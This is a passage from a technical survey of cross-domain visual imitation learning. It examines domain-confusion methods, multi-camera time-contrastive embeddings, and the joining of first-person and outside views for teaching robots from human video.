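where $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the example above, the labels are split half and half in one domain and all negative in the other, so $d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T)$ is about 0.558. With perfectly matched features the bound comes to only about 0.156, much weaker than the 0.5 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. It does cover features that match only partly, and it shows the same trade-off: if the labels differ, better-matched features mean a higher minimum error. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls algorithms that learn invariant features while minimising source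 error "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

A second problem remains even when the proportions match perfectly, as Zhao and colleagues illustrate with numbers on a line. Source examples are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target examples between 1 and 2. The upper half of the source and the lower half of the target are positive, so the rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies everything correctly. Now add 1 to each source example and subtract 1 from each target example. Both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But every point that is positive in one domain is now negative in the other, so the two error rates of any classifier sum to exactly 1, even though the general lower bound on that sum is 0 here. For the robot, this would mean features that match a full cup beside the hand with an empty cup beside the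 gripper. Neither the domain classifier nor a supply of filmed failures would necessarily reveal the swap.

These are worst cases, but there is some evidence of harm in practice. Zhao and colleagues used domain confusion to transfer a digit classifier between three image collections with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy in the target domain rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy in the source domain kept rising.

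### Limiting the information instead of removing it

The method still worked on three tasks because, as Cetin and Celiktutan (2021) point out in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, it never enforces the zero constraint. The weight $\lambda$ only sets a penalty, so the features can keep some information about the domain if it helps the expert classifier enough.

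They also give a toy example in which truly enforcing the zero constraint would prevent all learning. Each image consists of two bits, one for the domain and one for whether the agent is in the target state. The demonstrator is in the target state in 8 of 12 frames and the learner in 2 of 12, so a frame that shows the target state has an 80 per cent chance of coming from the demonstrator. A deterministic extractor, like the one Stadie and colleagues used, can satisfy the constraint only by discarding both bits.

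DisentanGAIL, Cetin and Celiktutan's own method, sets two limits on how much information the features may contain about the domain. For the demonstrations and the learner's current behaviour, the limit is 0.99 bits, which is just below the maximum of 1 bit but still stops the discriminator from relying on the domain alone. For footage of both agents acting randomly, the limit is 0.001 bits. Neither agent is attempting the task in this footage, so the researchers assume that both make about the same progress. If so, domain and skill are unrelated there, and near-perfect invariance need not remove any information about skill. The assumption seems fair for two simulated arms, but for a person and a robot it is less clear what random behaviour would be, or whether equal amounts of it would accomplish equal amounts of the task.

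A separate network estimates the mutual information, and DisentanGAIL adjusts the penalties during training to keep the estimate within the limits. However, the extractor can encode the domain in a form that the estimator does not detect, which Cetin and Celiktutan call domain information disguising. They counter it by using the higher of two independent estimates and by limiting how much small changes in the features can alter the expert classifier's output. Without either measure, the score on the pendulum with a changed body and colour fell from 0.918 to 0.750.

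The table gives average scores over five runs, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the demonstrator's performance. In every column, the two domains differ in body and appearance. The arm has two segments in one domain and three in the other, and one camera is tilted by 14.1 degrees. The hopper gains a thigh joint, and the half-cheetah can't move its feet in one domain. For pushing and striking, the demonstrator is an arm reshaped to resemble a very simplified human.

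| How the features are trained | Arm | Pendulum | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Pushing | Striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisentanGAIL | 0.860 | 0.918 | 0.749 | 0.712 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Domain confusion within DisentanGAIL | 0.523 | 0.786 | 0.619 | 0.486 | 0.747 | 0.554 |
| DisentanGAIL with nothing to hide the domain | 0.186 | 0.682 | 0.543 | 0.247 | 0.657 | 0.504 |
| Original program of Stadie and colleagues | 0.235 | 0.254 | 0.362 | 0.066 | −0.020 | 0.081 |

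The last row understates how well domain confusion can perform. The same penalty scored much higher when Cetin and Celiktutan put it into their own system, with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm and a different network. The second row is therefore the fairer comparison, and DisentanGAIL still scores higher in every column. Domain confusion also beats using no penalty in every column, though not by much for the hopper and for striking. However, it had the benefit of random footage, which the version in the third row lacked.

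Tightening the first limit is the closest thing to a direct test of the impossibility argument. When Cetin and Celiktutan lowered it from 0.99 bits to 0.25, the arm's score fell only from 0.860 to 0.848, while the pendulum's fell from 0.918 to 0.720. At 0.01 bits, close to the constraint that Stadie and colleagues wrote down, the arm scored 0.576 and the pendulum 0.630. Cetin and Celiktutan suggest that the arm tolerated tight limits better because its random exploration already covers many degrees of success, so the demonstrator's frames and the learner's differ less in how far the task has progressed. This fits the argument above that the damage depends on the difference in proportions. The scores vary a good deal between runs, especially for the pendulum, so the intermediate values are weak evidence.

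DisentanGAIL came closer to the demonstrator's performance in pushing and striking than in the two locomotion tasks. Cetin and Celiktutan hypothesise that this is because pushing and striking end in a recognisable state, such as a ball in a goal, while running is a continuous series of movements, and a change of body makes it unclear which movements to reward.

### Matching frames, random footage or actions

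*Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept the adversarial approach but applied it to larger differences in body. Its method, DIFF-IL, first matches the features of individual frames across domains, then those of four-frame sequences, where differences in speed and step size show up. To keep the extractor from discarding too much information, a decoder must reconstruct each image from its features.

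They also changed the reward. If expert behaviour looks very different from random behaviour, a classifier can call almost anything that isn't random "expert", and the learner then has little reason to get better. DIFF-IL therefore trains a second classifier on time labels. A frame at time $t$ of an expert video of length $H$ gets the label

$$y_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{H}+1\right)$$

which rises from one half to 1 over the video, while frames of random behaviour get 0. The reward combines the outputs of both classifiers, so the learner earns more for situations that resemble the end of a demonstration.

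On 14 transfers between simulated agents, DIFF-IL had the best average on 12, tied on one and came a close second on another. When a two-legged walker demonstrated running to a cheetah-like robot, DIFF-IL's average return, which depends on forward speed, was 4.54. D3IL, a 2024 method, reached 2.78, the method of Stadie and colleagues 1.38 and DisentanGAIL 0.06. DisentanGAIL never scored above 0.50 on the six locomotion transfers. Its good results with an extra joint or a pair of immobile feet do not seem to extend to an entirely different body, although a competing team ran these tests. DIFF-IL's scores depend on some tuning, because Kim, Lee and colleagues adjusted the weights of the matching losses separately for each environment.

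One limitation of DIFF-IL is that the learned reward can capture the demonstrator's speed limit as well as the task. The cheetah's task was to run as fast as possible, but it reached only 2.32 after watching a one-legged hopper, about half of what it managed after watching the walker. The researchers explain that the learner inherits this limit because the hopper can't go any faster.

*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) introduces XIPER, which translates the learner's images into the demonstrator's domain instead of learning invariant features. The translated images go to a video model trained only on expert behaviour. The reward is higher when the model assigns a higher probability to the next translated image, given up to 16 earlier ones. The translator trains against a critic, but the policy has no adversary. The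 translator's training images show only random behaviour from both domains, so XIPER, like the second limit in DisentanGAIL, matches the domains on footage where neither agent is attempting the task.

Yang and colleagues tested XIPER on eight simulated tasks where the agent's colour changes and three where its body is thicker, and report higher returns than three rival methods on most of them. One rival was domain confusion, an older method, run with the same modern reinforcement learning algorithm as XIPER. It settled early on a poor solution, so they stopped its training after 5 million steps and gave the other methods 10 million. This result suggests that weak reinforcement learning is not the only reason domain confusion scores poorly. However, three runs per task are few, and thickening a body is a small change compared with replacing a walker with a cheetah.

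*EgoBridge* (2025) addresses the larger gap between human and robot. It trains one policy on both first-person human video and robot data, and matches the two domains with optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution must be moved to become another. The important difference is that it compares features and actions jointly. A human frame and a robot frame count as close only if the two agents are also doing similar things, which should discourage the kind of swap in Zhao and colleagues' example. On three real manipulation tasks, *EgoBridge* raised the success rate by 44 percentage points over other methods that add human data to robot training. It also handled objects, scenes and tasks that appeared only in the human data, where the other methods failed entirely. Because both datasets consist of purposeful demonstrations, the imbalance between expert and non-expert footage largely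 disappears. However, the method also needs robot demonstrations, and actions that can be compared across the two datasets, whereas Stadie and colleagues' learner needed only images from the demonstrator's domain and its own trial and error.

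## What can several cameras filming at once teach?

Filming the same moment with two cameras helps separate the camera angle from the scene, because any difference between the images must come from the cameras. This is more direct than domain confusion, which penalises any feature that reveals the angle, even one the learner needs. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) used such pairs to train an embedding without labels, then used distances in that embedding to reward a robot for copying a person.

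### Pulling views together and pushing moments apart

The method trains on triplets of images. The anchor $x^a$ is a frame from one camera, and the positive $x^p$ is the other camera's frame from the same instant. The negative $x^n$ comes from a different moment in the same sequence. The embedding $f$ should satisfy

$$\|f(x^a)-f(x^p)\|^2 + m \;<\; \|f(x^a)-f(x^n)\|^2$$

for every triplet. The margin $m$, set to 0.2, stops the network from mapping every image to the same point, since both distances would then be zero and the inequality would fail. *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) writes the same condition as a loss:

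$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(\|f(x^a)-f(x^p)\|^2 - \|f(x^a)-f(x^n)\|^2 + m,\; 0\big)$$

An embedding that recorded the camera's angle would place the anchor and positive far apart, which would raise the loss. Recording the colour of the tablecloth wouldn't lower the loss, because the colour is the same in the anchor, positive and negative. The loss falls only when the embedding records things that both cameras can see and that change over time, such as the pose of the hand, its contact with the bottle or the level of liquid in the cup. Recording a clock on the wall or the bend of the demonstrator's elbow would also lower the loss, whether or not the task depends on them.

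Sermanet and colleagues also trained a version on single-camera video, which is much easier to find. The positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and the negative is more than 0.4 seconds away. Because the video never shows one moment from two angles, this version can tell frames apart by anything that changes over time, including camera movement.

Both versions embed one frame at a time, and a still image of a tilted bottle doesn't show whether the bottle is going up or down. *Learning Actionable Representations from Visual Observations* (2018) reports that the original method has difficulty encoding motion for this reason, and embeds several frames together instead.

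### What the embedding learned about pouring

Sermanet and colleagues used two synchronised smartphones to film people pouring liquids, to find out what the embedding captures. One phone showed the pourer's own viewpoint, and a second person moved the other freely. The training set had 133 sequences of about five seconds each, roughly 11 minutes in total, and the test set had 30 sequences.

For each frame of one test video, the researchers found the nearest frame of another video in the embedding. The alignment error is the distance from this match to the correct place, as a share of the segment's length. A person had marked the correct places by labelling four events, such as the first frame with flowing liquid. The researchers also checked whether matched frames agreed on five attributes. The table gives the errors in per cent.

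| Measure | Random frame | Single-view | Multi-view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 28.1 | 25.8 | 18.8 |
| Hand touches the container | 49.9 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| Container is within pouring distance | 48.9 | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| Tilt of the container | 74.5 | 41.2 | 34.8 |
| Liquid is flowing | 49.2 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| Receiving cup contains liquid | 48.4 | 31.9 | 31.5 |

The second camera clearly improved alignment, where the single-view version barely beat chance. It also helped with the hand and container attributes, but made almost no difference to the two liquid attributes. An older method, which learns by judging whether frames are in the right order, had an error of 28.0 per cent on whether the cup contained liquid, lower than both versions. So there is fairly good evidence that the embedding captures contact and pose, but the evidence that it captures liquid level is weaker than we would expect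 from the argument based on the loss.

### A reward tied to the clock

Let $v_t$ be the embedding of frame $t$ of a human demonstration, and $w_t$ the embedding of the robot's camera image at the same time step. The reward is

$$R(v_t, w_t) = -\alpha\,\|w_t - v_t\|^2 \;-\; \beta\sqrt{\gamma + \|w_t - v_t\|^2}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights chosen by experiment and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The second part resembles the Huber loss, a standard error measure that grows more slowly than the square for large errors. With both weights at 1, moving from distance 10 to distance 9 gains 19 points from the squared part and about 1 from the other. Moving from 0.1 to 0 gains only 0.01 from the squared part but nearly 0.1 from the other. The squared part therefore drives large corrections early in training, and the Huber-style part keeps refining the motion once it is nearly right.

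For the robot study, Sermanet and colleagues trained an embedding on about an hour of multi-view video. Around 20 minutes showed people pouring, another 20 showed people doing other things with cups and bottles, such as tipping them over, and the last 20 showed robot arms handling cups. A seven-jointed KUKA arm then had to copy a single video of a person pouring liquid, but with orange beads in place of the liquid. Because pouring depends mostly on the wrist, the researchers gave the wrist joint extra random movement at the start for every method they compared.

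After 10 iterations of 10 attempts each, the arm poured consistently well, as judged by the weight of beads in the receiving cup. With a different human demonstration, it needed 20 iterations. The robot failed to learn the task with any other representation, including the single-view version trained on the same footage. This is strong evidence that pairing the views made the difference, not the extra video, though it comes from one task and two demonstrations. In simulation, another arm learned to move plates between dish racks in 10 iterations, after a person demonstrated the task by controlling a free-floating gripper in virtual reality.

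Because this reward compares frames at the same time step, it has the timing problem that put the tweezers at a disadvantage against the bare hand. It can favour an incomplete movement over a complete one. For example, suppose a person tips a jug at 45 degrees per second, reaches 90 degrees after two seconds and has the jug upright again after four. A robot whose wrist turns half as fast could make the full movement slowly, or it could turn back at 45 degrees. We can assume that distance in the embedding is proportional to the difference in tilt, with 45 degrees as one unit.

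| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0° | 45° | 90° | 45° | 0° | |
| Robot that tips the jug fully | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° | 5.5 |
| Robot that turns back halfway | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 22.5° | 0° | 1.5 |

The robot that turns back gets the better score, although it may not have poured anything. It also scores better on the Huber-style part. The KUKA arm could presumably keep up with its demonstrator, so the pouring study didn't expose this problem.

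Huey and colleagues did not test this reward, but they tested a similar one that matches each learner frame only to demonstration frames from around the same time. They kept the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. The similar reward did best among the frame-matching methods but still scored poorly. In one example, the agent spent equal time on each stage of opening a door and ran out of time before opening it. Rewards based on task progress avoid this problem because they don't use the time index.

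### Does the embedding ignore the body?

Sermanet and colleagues describe their representation as invariant to the agent as well as the viewpoint. The triplet loss can't guarantee this. Anchor, positive and negative all come from one sequence, and a sequence shows either a person or a robot, so no triplet ever compares a hand with a gripper. Take any embedding $f$ and change it only for images of the robot:

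$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ shows a person} \\ Q f(x) + b & \text{if } x \text{ shows a robot} \end{cases}$$

where $Q$ is a rotation and $b$ a shift. Rotating and shifting all the robot's points together leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the loss is exactly the same for $f'$ as for $f$. But the distance between a pouring hand and a pouring gripper, on which the reward depends, can now be almost anything.

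Any match between the bodies must therefore come from somewhere else. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that objects with similar functions line up naturally in the embedding because they share some of their appearance and use. This is plausible, since one network processes both kinds of image, its starting features were trained on ordinary photographs, and both kinds of image contain cups. They also report that it was important to include some clips of robot arms in the training data, so that the learner's body appeared there. These clips didn't have to show successful pouring.

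The researchers tested the match more directly by having a Fetch robot copy human poses. They trained an embedding on about two hours of footage of people and three hours of a robot moving at random, filmed from three angles. A small added network learned to predict the robot's joint positions from images of the robot, using the robot's own joint readings, which are available without extra work. At test time, the researchers gave the network images of people. They measured error as the distance between the predicted joint positions and those of the robot pose the person was trying to imitate, as a percentage of each joint's range.

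| Training signal | Joint error |
|---|---|
| None (random possible positions) | 42.4% |
| Robot's own joint readings | 38.8% |
| People imitating known robot poses | 33.4% |
| Time-contrastive training and robot's own readings | 32.1% |
| All three signals | 29.5% |

Time-contrastive training helped, and combining it with the robot's own readings worked better than using labelled human examples, which were hard to collect. But the combination's error was only about a quarter lower than that of random guessing. Sermanet and colleagues caution that the measure is not very informative here, because people imitate a robot in different ways and differences in anatomy make a perfect copy impossible. For the joint that swings the shoulder sideways, the version without human labels did worse than random guessing. The people in the unlabelled footage were also imitating a robot, which probably made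 the two sets of poses easier to match.

The evidence on viewpoint is clearer. The researchers tested the version that used all three signals on new camera angles, both between and beyond those used in training. Its error rose but stayed below that of the network trained only on labelled human examples.

In *Manipulator-Independent Representations for Visual Imitation*, Zhou, Aytar and Bousmalis (2021) tested the time-contrastive loss on demonstrators that were absent from the training data. They paired two simulated versions of the same movement instead of two camera views. In some pairs, the arm was visible in one version and invisible in the other, so pulling the two frames together made the embedding depend less on the arm. A simulated robot then tried to follow videos of other manipulators stacking blocks. With the time-contrastive embedding, it lifted the block in 85 per cent of attempts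 when the demonstrator was a simulated three-fingered hand, 27 per cent when it was a real robot, and never when it was a human hand. With their own method, the robot lifted the block in 50 per cent of attempts when following the human hand, but completed the stack in only 11 per cent.

The zero is due partly to the loss, not only to the change of body. The version Zhou and colleagues tested penalises confusing a frame with the next one as heavily as confusing it with one 50 steps later. When they made the penalty milder for nearby frames, the success rate for lifting after human demonstrations rose from 0 to 40 per cent. Their full method also trains the embedding to predict which action leads towards a goal. The pairs of matching frames with different bodies came from a simulator, which can replay one movement with different arms. A hand and a gripper cannot be filmed this way, because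 they cannot make the same movement with the same pen at the same time.

### Newer uses of synchronised cameras

Researchers still use synchronised cameras, but less often to learn similar representations of whole images from different views. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a robot policy to choose consistent actions across three cameras. It excludes recordings made separately from different positions, because the robot may not have been in the same state in each one.

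Several views can also improve a reward. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) trains a model of task progress on 3,400 hours of multi-view video, on the grounds that objects often block a single camera's view of fine details. The benefit may be modest when a single view is already good. In the real-robot tests of *AnyviewMeter* (2026), a comparison model's rank correlation for task progress was between 0.844 and 0.849 with either a fixed or a wrist camera, and 0.869 when it averaged the two.

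Other recent work applies the idea to movements. A latent action is a short code for what changed between two frames, and it can stand in for the robot commands that human video lacks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MVP-LAM*, infer a code $z_t^{u}$ from camera $u$ and require it to predict the next frame from a different camera $v$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v \neq u} \big\| o^{v}_{t+1} - D(o^{v}_t,\, z^{u}_t) \big\|^2$$

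Here $o^v_t$ is a set of image features and $D$ is the network that makes the prediction. A code that described how the image shifted in camera $u$ would help little in predicting the view from camera $v$, so the loss favours codes that describe the movement itself. *LAWM-3D* (2026) likewise uses latent actions from one view of human video to predict another.

When Lee and colleagues removed this loss but kept the multi-view data, the codes carried less than half as much information about the robot's real actions. A lag of up to four frames between the cameras made little difference. On four simulated tasks, a policy pretrained on these codes succeeded 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 39.6 per cent for its single-view predecessor. Lee and colleagues did not test the policy on a real robot.

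*Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (Hausdörfer, Minzenmay and colleagues, 2026) combines both views before computing a single code, which makes depth easier to recover. On three simulated benchmarks with few robot demonstrations, the method averaged 56.2 per cent, compared with 48.9 for one view and 49.1 for the team's reimplementation of *MVP-LAM*. This suggests that the benefit of a second camera depends heavily on how the method combines the views, although the reimplementation may perform worse than the original *MVP-LAM*.

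Hausdörfer and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot with human-hand videos. The success rate was 46 per cent after pretraining on two views and 21 per cent after pretraining on one. Without any robot demonstrations of the new tasks, success was only about 20 per cent, even though the training data included 600 robot demonstrations of other tasks. Adding human video reduced the share of attempts that failed because of a wrong plan, such as closing the gripper far from the object, from 52 to 23 per cent. Missed grasps made up about half of the remaining failures. Closing a gripper changes few pixels, so the action is hard to recover from video even with a second camera.

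## How are first-person and outside views of a task joined?

Videos from a camera on the demonstrator's head and one on a tripod across the room may have little in common except the objects in her hands. Researchers call first-person footage egocentric and outside footage exocentric. According to *Ego-Exo4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2023), egocentric video captures close-up contact between hands and objects and shows what the wearer is attending to, while exocentric video captures the pose of the whole body and the surroundings.

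In the pen example, a head camera shows the fingers closing around the pens, but the picture swings whenever the person looks up, and her shoulders and stance are out of frame. A tripod camera gives a steady view of the table, the cup and the whole arm, but if it is on the wrong side, the back of the hand hides the grasp. A camera on a robot's wrist also misses things, either because a large object blocks the view or because something the task depends on is outside the frame (*UMIGen*, 2025).

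### When two actions look the same

Suppose the tripod stands behind the hand, so that the fingers may be gripping a pen or only resting against it. Call these two states $s_1$ and $s_2$, and let $v$ be the function that turns a state into a camera image. If the images are identical, then for every embedding $f$

$$v(s_1)=v(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\; f(v(s_1))=f(v(s_2))$$

A reward computed from this image must therefore be the same for both states, and more training can't change that because the image lacks the information needed to tell them apart. Domain confusion can fail in a different way, by discarding information that the image does contain.

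Video often helps where a single frame doesn't, because it shows whether the hand rises with the pen a second later. But if a hidden difference, such as how hard the fingers squeeze a rigid pen, has no visible effect later, video from this camera can't reveal it.

Adding a second camera may not be enough if the two cameras never film the same attempt. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Singla and Weinberger, 2023) gives an example, which we can adapt to the pens. A grasp succeeds only if the jaws are over the pen and at the right height. An overhead camera shows only whether the jaws are over the pen, and a side camera shows only whether they are at the right height.

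| | Demonstrator | Another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Over the pen and at the right height | 50% | 0% |
| Over the pen only | 0% | 50% |
| At the right height only | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 0% |
| Overhead camera shows the jaws over the pen | 50% | 50% |
| Side camera shows the right height | 50% | 50% |

The demonstrator succeeds half the time and the other agent never does. A learner that sees each attempt through only one camera gets the same statistics from both agents, even after a million attempts. Two synchronised cameras would reveal the difference at once, because they show which positions and heights occur together.

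### Choosing where to look

Klein and colleagues study a learner that must decide where to watch from. Their motivating example is a kitchen robot learning to chop vegetables, where the side view shows how the knife moves and the front view shows where the fingers go. Before each demonstration, the learner picks one view $v$ from a finite set $\mathcal{V}$ and keeps it until the demonstration ends.

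For their main positive result, they describe each state and action by a list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights $w^*$ whose length is at most 1. Each view shows a linear transformation of the features, $A_v\phi(s,a)$. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the discounted total of the features that policy $\pi$ produces on average, and let $\bar A$ be all the matrices $A_v$ stacked on top of each other. If the learner matches the demonstrator's totals to within $\varepsilon/|\mathcal{V}|$ in every view, then

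$$\big|\langle w^*,\,\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi_L)\rangle\big| \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(\bar A)} + \rho(\bar A; w^*)\,\mathrm{diam}\,\mu(\Pi)$$

The left side is the difference in reward between demonstrator and learner. On the right, $\rho$ measures how strongly the reward depends on directions in feature space that no view shows, and $\mathrm{diam}\,\mu(\Pi)$ is the largest difference in feature totals between any two policies the learner could adopt. The number $\sigma$ measures how clearly the views show the faintest direction they show at all.

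For example, a gripper might have two features, its horizontal and vertical position, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. If one camera shows only the horizontal position, $\rho$ is 0.8, so even a perfect match in that view guarantees little. With a second camera that shows the vertical position, $\rho$ drops to 0 and $\sigma$ is 1. If the second camera instead stands almost beside the first and shows the horizontal position plus a tenth of the vertical one, the two images still determine both positions, so $\rho$ is 0, but $1/\sigma$ is about 14. A small mismatch in the images could then cause a loss of reward about 14 times as large.

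This guarantee doesn't cover the grasping example because its reward isn't a weighted sum. Neither condition earns anything without the other. Klein and colleagues prove that in such cases the learner can match every view perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly relative to the demonstrator. They also show that a learner that matches whole sequences of features can still reach the demonstrator's performance if the features that interact in the reward are all visible together in a single view that doesn't distort them nonlinearly. For the grasp, one camera at an oblique angle might be enough.

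Their first experiment used 10-by-10 grid worlds with four types of object to collect, and the learner knew the dynamics. Many of the views were nearly redundant, so choosing views at random wasted demonstrations. Over 100 random worlds, three active strategies earned clearly more reward than random choice for the first two-thirds of the demonstrations. After that, random choice caught up with two of the three.

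The second experiment used images of a moving point and of a simulated two-jointed arm. Klein and colleagues extended the adversarial method of Stadie and colleagues with discriminators for the different views. The learner had the same body as the demonstrator and saw both its own and the demonstrator's behaviour from the same viewpoint, so the experiment isolates the choice of view. One selection rule favoured views in which the learner was still easy to tell from the demonstrator, and added a bonus for views the learner had rarely tried. This rule came first or second in every scenario when combined with a discriminator that adapts its image processing to the view.

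Even so, the learner wasted many demonstrations. In the hardest version of the point task, six of the eight views were blank, so random choice picked a blank view 75 per cent of the time. The best combination still picked one 61.4 per cent of the time. Another rule, which favoured views unlike the others, worked best for the arm when only one of the six views was useful, but worst in the easy scenario, probably because the useless view was the odd one out there.

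### Recording both views at once

The most direct way to join the views is to film a task from both at the same time. For *Ego-Exo4D*, 740 people in 13 cities wore camera glasses while four or five stationary cameras filmed them. Their activities included cooking, repairing bicycles, dancing and climbing, in 123 places. The dataset contains 5,035 recordings and 1,286 hours of video across all the cameras. To synchronise the cameras, the researchers showed each one a sequence of QR codes that encoded the time, then checked that every stationary camera was within one frame of the glasses.

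Grauman and colleagues set four families of benchmark tasks: relating the two views, recognising the steps of a procedure, judging skill, and estimating body and hand pose from first-person video. The step-recognition task is a good test of whether outside views help, because a model may train on both views but receives only first-person video at test time. It chooses among 278 steps, such as adding dried herbs or fitting a tyre.

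| How the model uses the views in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-person video only | 35.9% |
| Both views, as additional examples to classify | 31.0% |
| A model with both views teaches a model with first-person video only | 39.5% |
| The model first learns which clips from the two views belong together | 41.5% |

The last method applies the idea behind the multi-camera loss of Sermanet and colleagues to whole clips instead of single frames. Both cameras filmed the same performances, so the drop from 35.9 to 31.0 per cent can't come from differences in people or places. Outside video made this model worse until its training connected the two views. A different model, already trained on paired video and text from the same dataset, gained about one point from outside video without explicit matching.

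Finding the same object in both views is difficult. The researchers gave models an object's outline in one view and asked for its outline in the other. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover together. The best baseline scored 34.9 per cent when given the first-person outline and 27.1 per cent when given the outside one. Many of the objects are only a few pixels across in the outside view, and hands often cover them in the first-person view.

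### Aligning videos that nobody synchronised

Most existing video comes from one camera. *Learning Fine-grained View-Invariant Representations from Unpaired Ego-Exo Videos via Temporal Alignment* (Xue and Grauman, 2023) introduces AE2, a method that does not require both views to show the same performance. It needs only first-person and outside videos with the same action label, such as "pour milk". The people, places and speeds may differ.

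AE2 relies on dynamic time warping, a standard technique for matching two sequences that run at different speeds. Let $c_{i,j}$ be the cost of matching frame $i$ of one video to frame $j$ of the other, which is low when their embeddings are similar. The cheapest way to match the videos up to those two frames then costs

$$R(i,j) = c_{i,j} + \min\big[R(i-1,j-1),\; R(i-1,j),\; R(i,j-1)\big]$$

Each of the three options advances both videos or only one, so a slow stretch in one video can match a single frame in the other, but neither video can run backwards. Training adjusts the embedding to lower the total mismatch between matched frames, using a smooth version of the minimum.

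Training only to minimise the mismatch between aligned videos can produce trivial embeddings, so Xue and Grauman add a comparison with a reversed video. Suppose one video shows reach, pour, pour, finish and the other reach, pour, finish, and each matched pair adds 0 to the total if the stages agree and 1 if they don't. The total is 0 in the normal order and 2 with the first video reversed, because both ends then mismatch. AE2 penalises the embedding whenever the total is higher in the normal order than in the reversed one. The comparison doesn't help with an action that looks the same in both directions, such as opening a drawer and shutting it again.

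The other addition is a detector that finds hands and the objects they touch, because the two views have these in common. The table gives scores out of 100 for recognising the stages of breaking an egg. In the last two columns, the classifier learned the stages from one view and was tested on the other.

| Method | Synchronised video | Standard test | First-person to outside | Outside to first-person |
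|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-camera loss | Required | 59.9 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| Temporal cycle-consistency, another alignment method | Not required | 59.8 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| AE2 | Not required | 66.2 | 57.4 | 71.7 |

These results show that a method can do without synchronised recordings and lose very little. Time warping alone scored 58.5 on the standard test, slightly below the multi-camera loss. Adding the detector raised the score to 62.9, and adding the reversed videos raised it to 66.2. The results don't show that alignment is better than synchronisation, because AE2 also has the detector.

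A method that performs well within views can do much worse between them. On tennis forehands, where the first-person and outside videos come from different players, temporal cycle-consistency scored 80.2 at retrieving frames from the same stage of the stroke in the standard test, but 55.8 and 47.3 in the two cross-view tests. AE2 scored 86.8, 81.5 and 82.1 on the same three tests.

AE2 did much worse on clips of people pouring liquids in uncontrolled settings than on clips of people pouring milk in a controlled one. It scored 0.09 on the first and 0.91 on the second, on a measure of how well two videos stay in step, where 1 is perfect. Xue and Grauman attribute the gap to noise in real-world video. They did not test AE2 on a robot, and every video shows a person, so the results cover changes of viewpoint but not of body.

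### Generating the missing view

A third approach is to generate the first-person video that a head camera would have recorded. Grauman and colleagues split this into predicting where an object would appear in the first-person view and what it would look like there. Their model takes five frames of outside video and the object's outline in each.

Location was the much harder problem. Even after the researchers shifted the predicted outlines to the correct centre, a model without the head camera's position scored only 5.3 per cent on the overlap measure, and one with that position scored 10.3 per cent. When they supplied the true outline, another model often filled it with a convincing image, but an ordinary outside video doesn't contain that outline.

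*VBot Exo2Ego Policy* (2026) trains a video generator to convert outside views into first-person ones, using real paired videos from synchronised iPhones with depth sensors. Training gives extra weight to hands and the objects they handle, and requires the generated hands to have joints that other software can locate. This should make the output more useful to a robot than general realism would. But the generator can't recover a grasp that is hidden from the outside camera. If gripping and resting look identical from outside, it receives the same input for both and can only produce a likely hand pose. That guess will usually be right for ordinary grasps but may be wrong for the unusual ones that a learner most needs to see.

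Generating a missing view is more reliable when it is a modest shift of a known one. *EgoDemoGen* (2025) addresses robots whose own camera has moved. These robots express their actions relative to the camera, so the shift changes the correct commands as well as the image. The method recalculates the robot's path for the new viewpoint, discards paths the arm can't follow, and generates matching video. The generator starts from the recorded scene, reprojected to the new viewpoint, so it has to fill in less than one that works from a distant outside camera. The original demonstrations are the robot's own, so the method doesn't address a change of body.

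### Where a robot should put its camera

*SID* (2026) compares viewpoints using the same 50 demonstrations, filmed simultaneously by a fixed outside camera and a camera on the robot's end-effector. The researchers trained one policy on each set of images, and the policy trained on end-effector images did much better on all six tasks. They attribute this partly to the robot's ability to move the end-effector camera as it works, which lets it steer back towards views that resemble its training data. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a close view from that of a movable one.

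Cho, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EgoAVFlow* that a robot with a movable camera often fails to keep the important parts of a scene in view if it copies the head movements in human video. Their system learns from first-person human video how points in the scene will move, then adjusts the planned camera path to keep the important ones visible. In real-world tests with changing viewpoints, it consistently did better than earlier methods based on human demonstrations, although those methods may differ from it in more than the choice of view. People's head movements depend on how their necks turn and what they remember about the scene, so a robot that copies them is copying the demonstrator's body, whereas keeping the relevant objects in sight is closer to the task. *EgoReveal* (2026) takes the opposite approach and learns to control the viewpoint from first-person demonstrations, for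 tasks in which objects are partly hidden.

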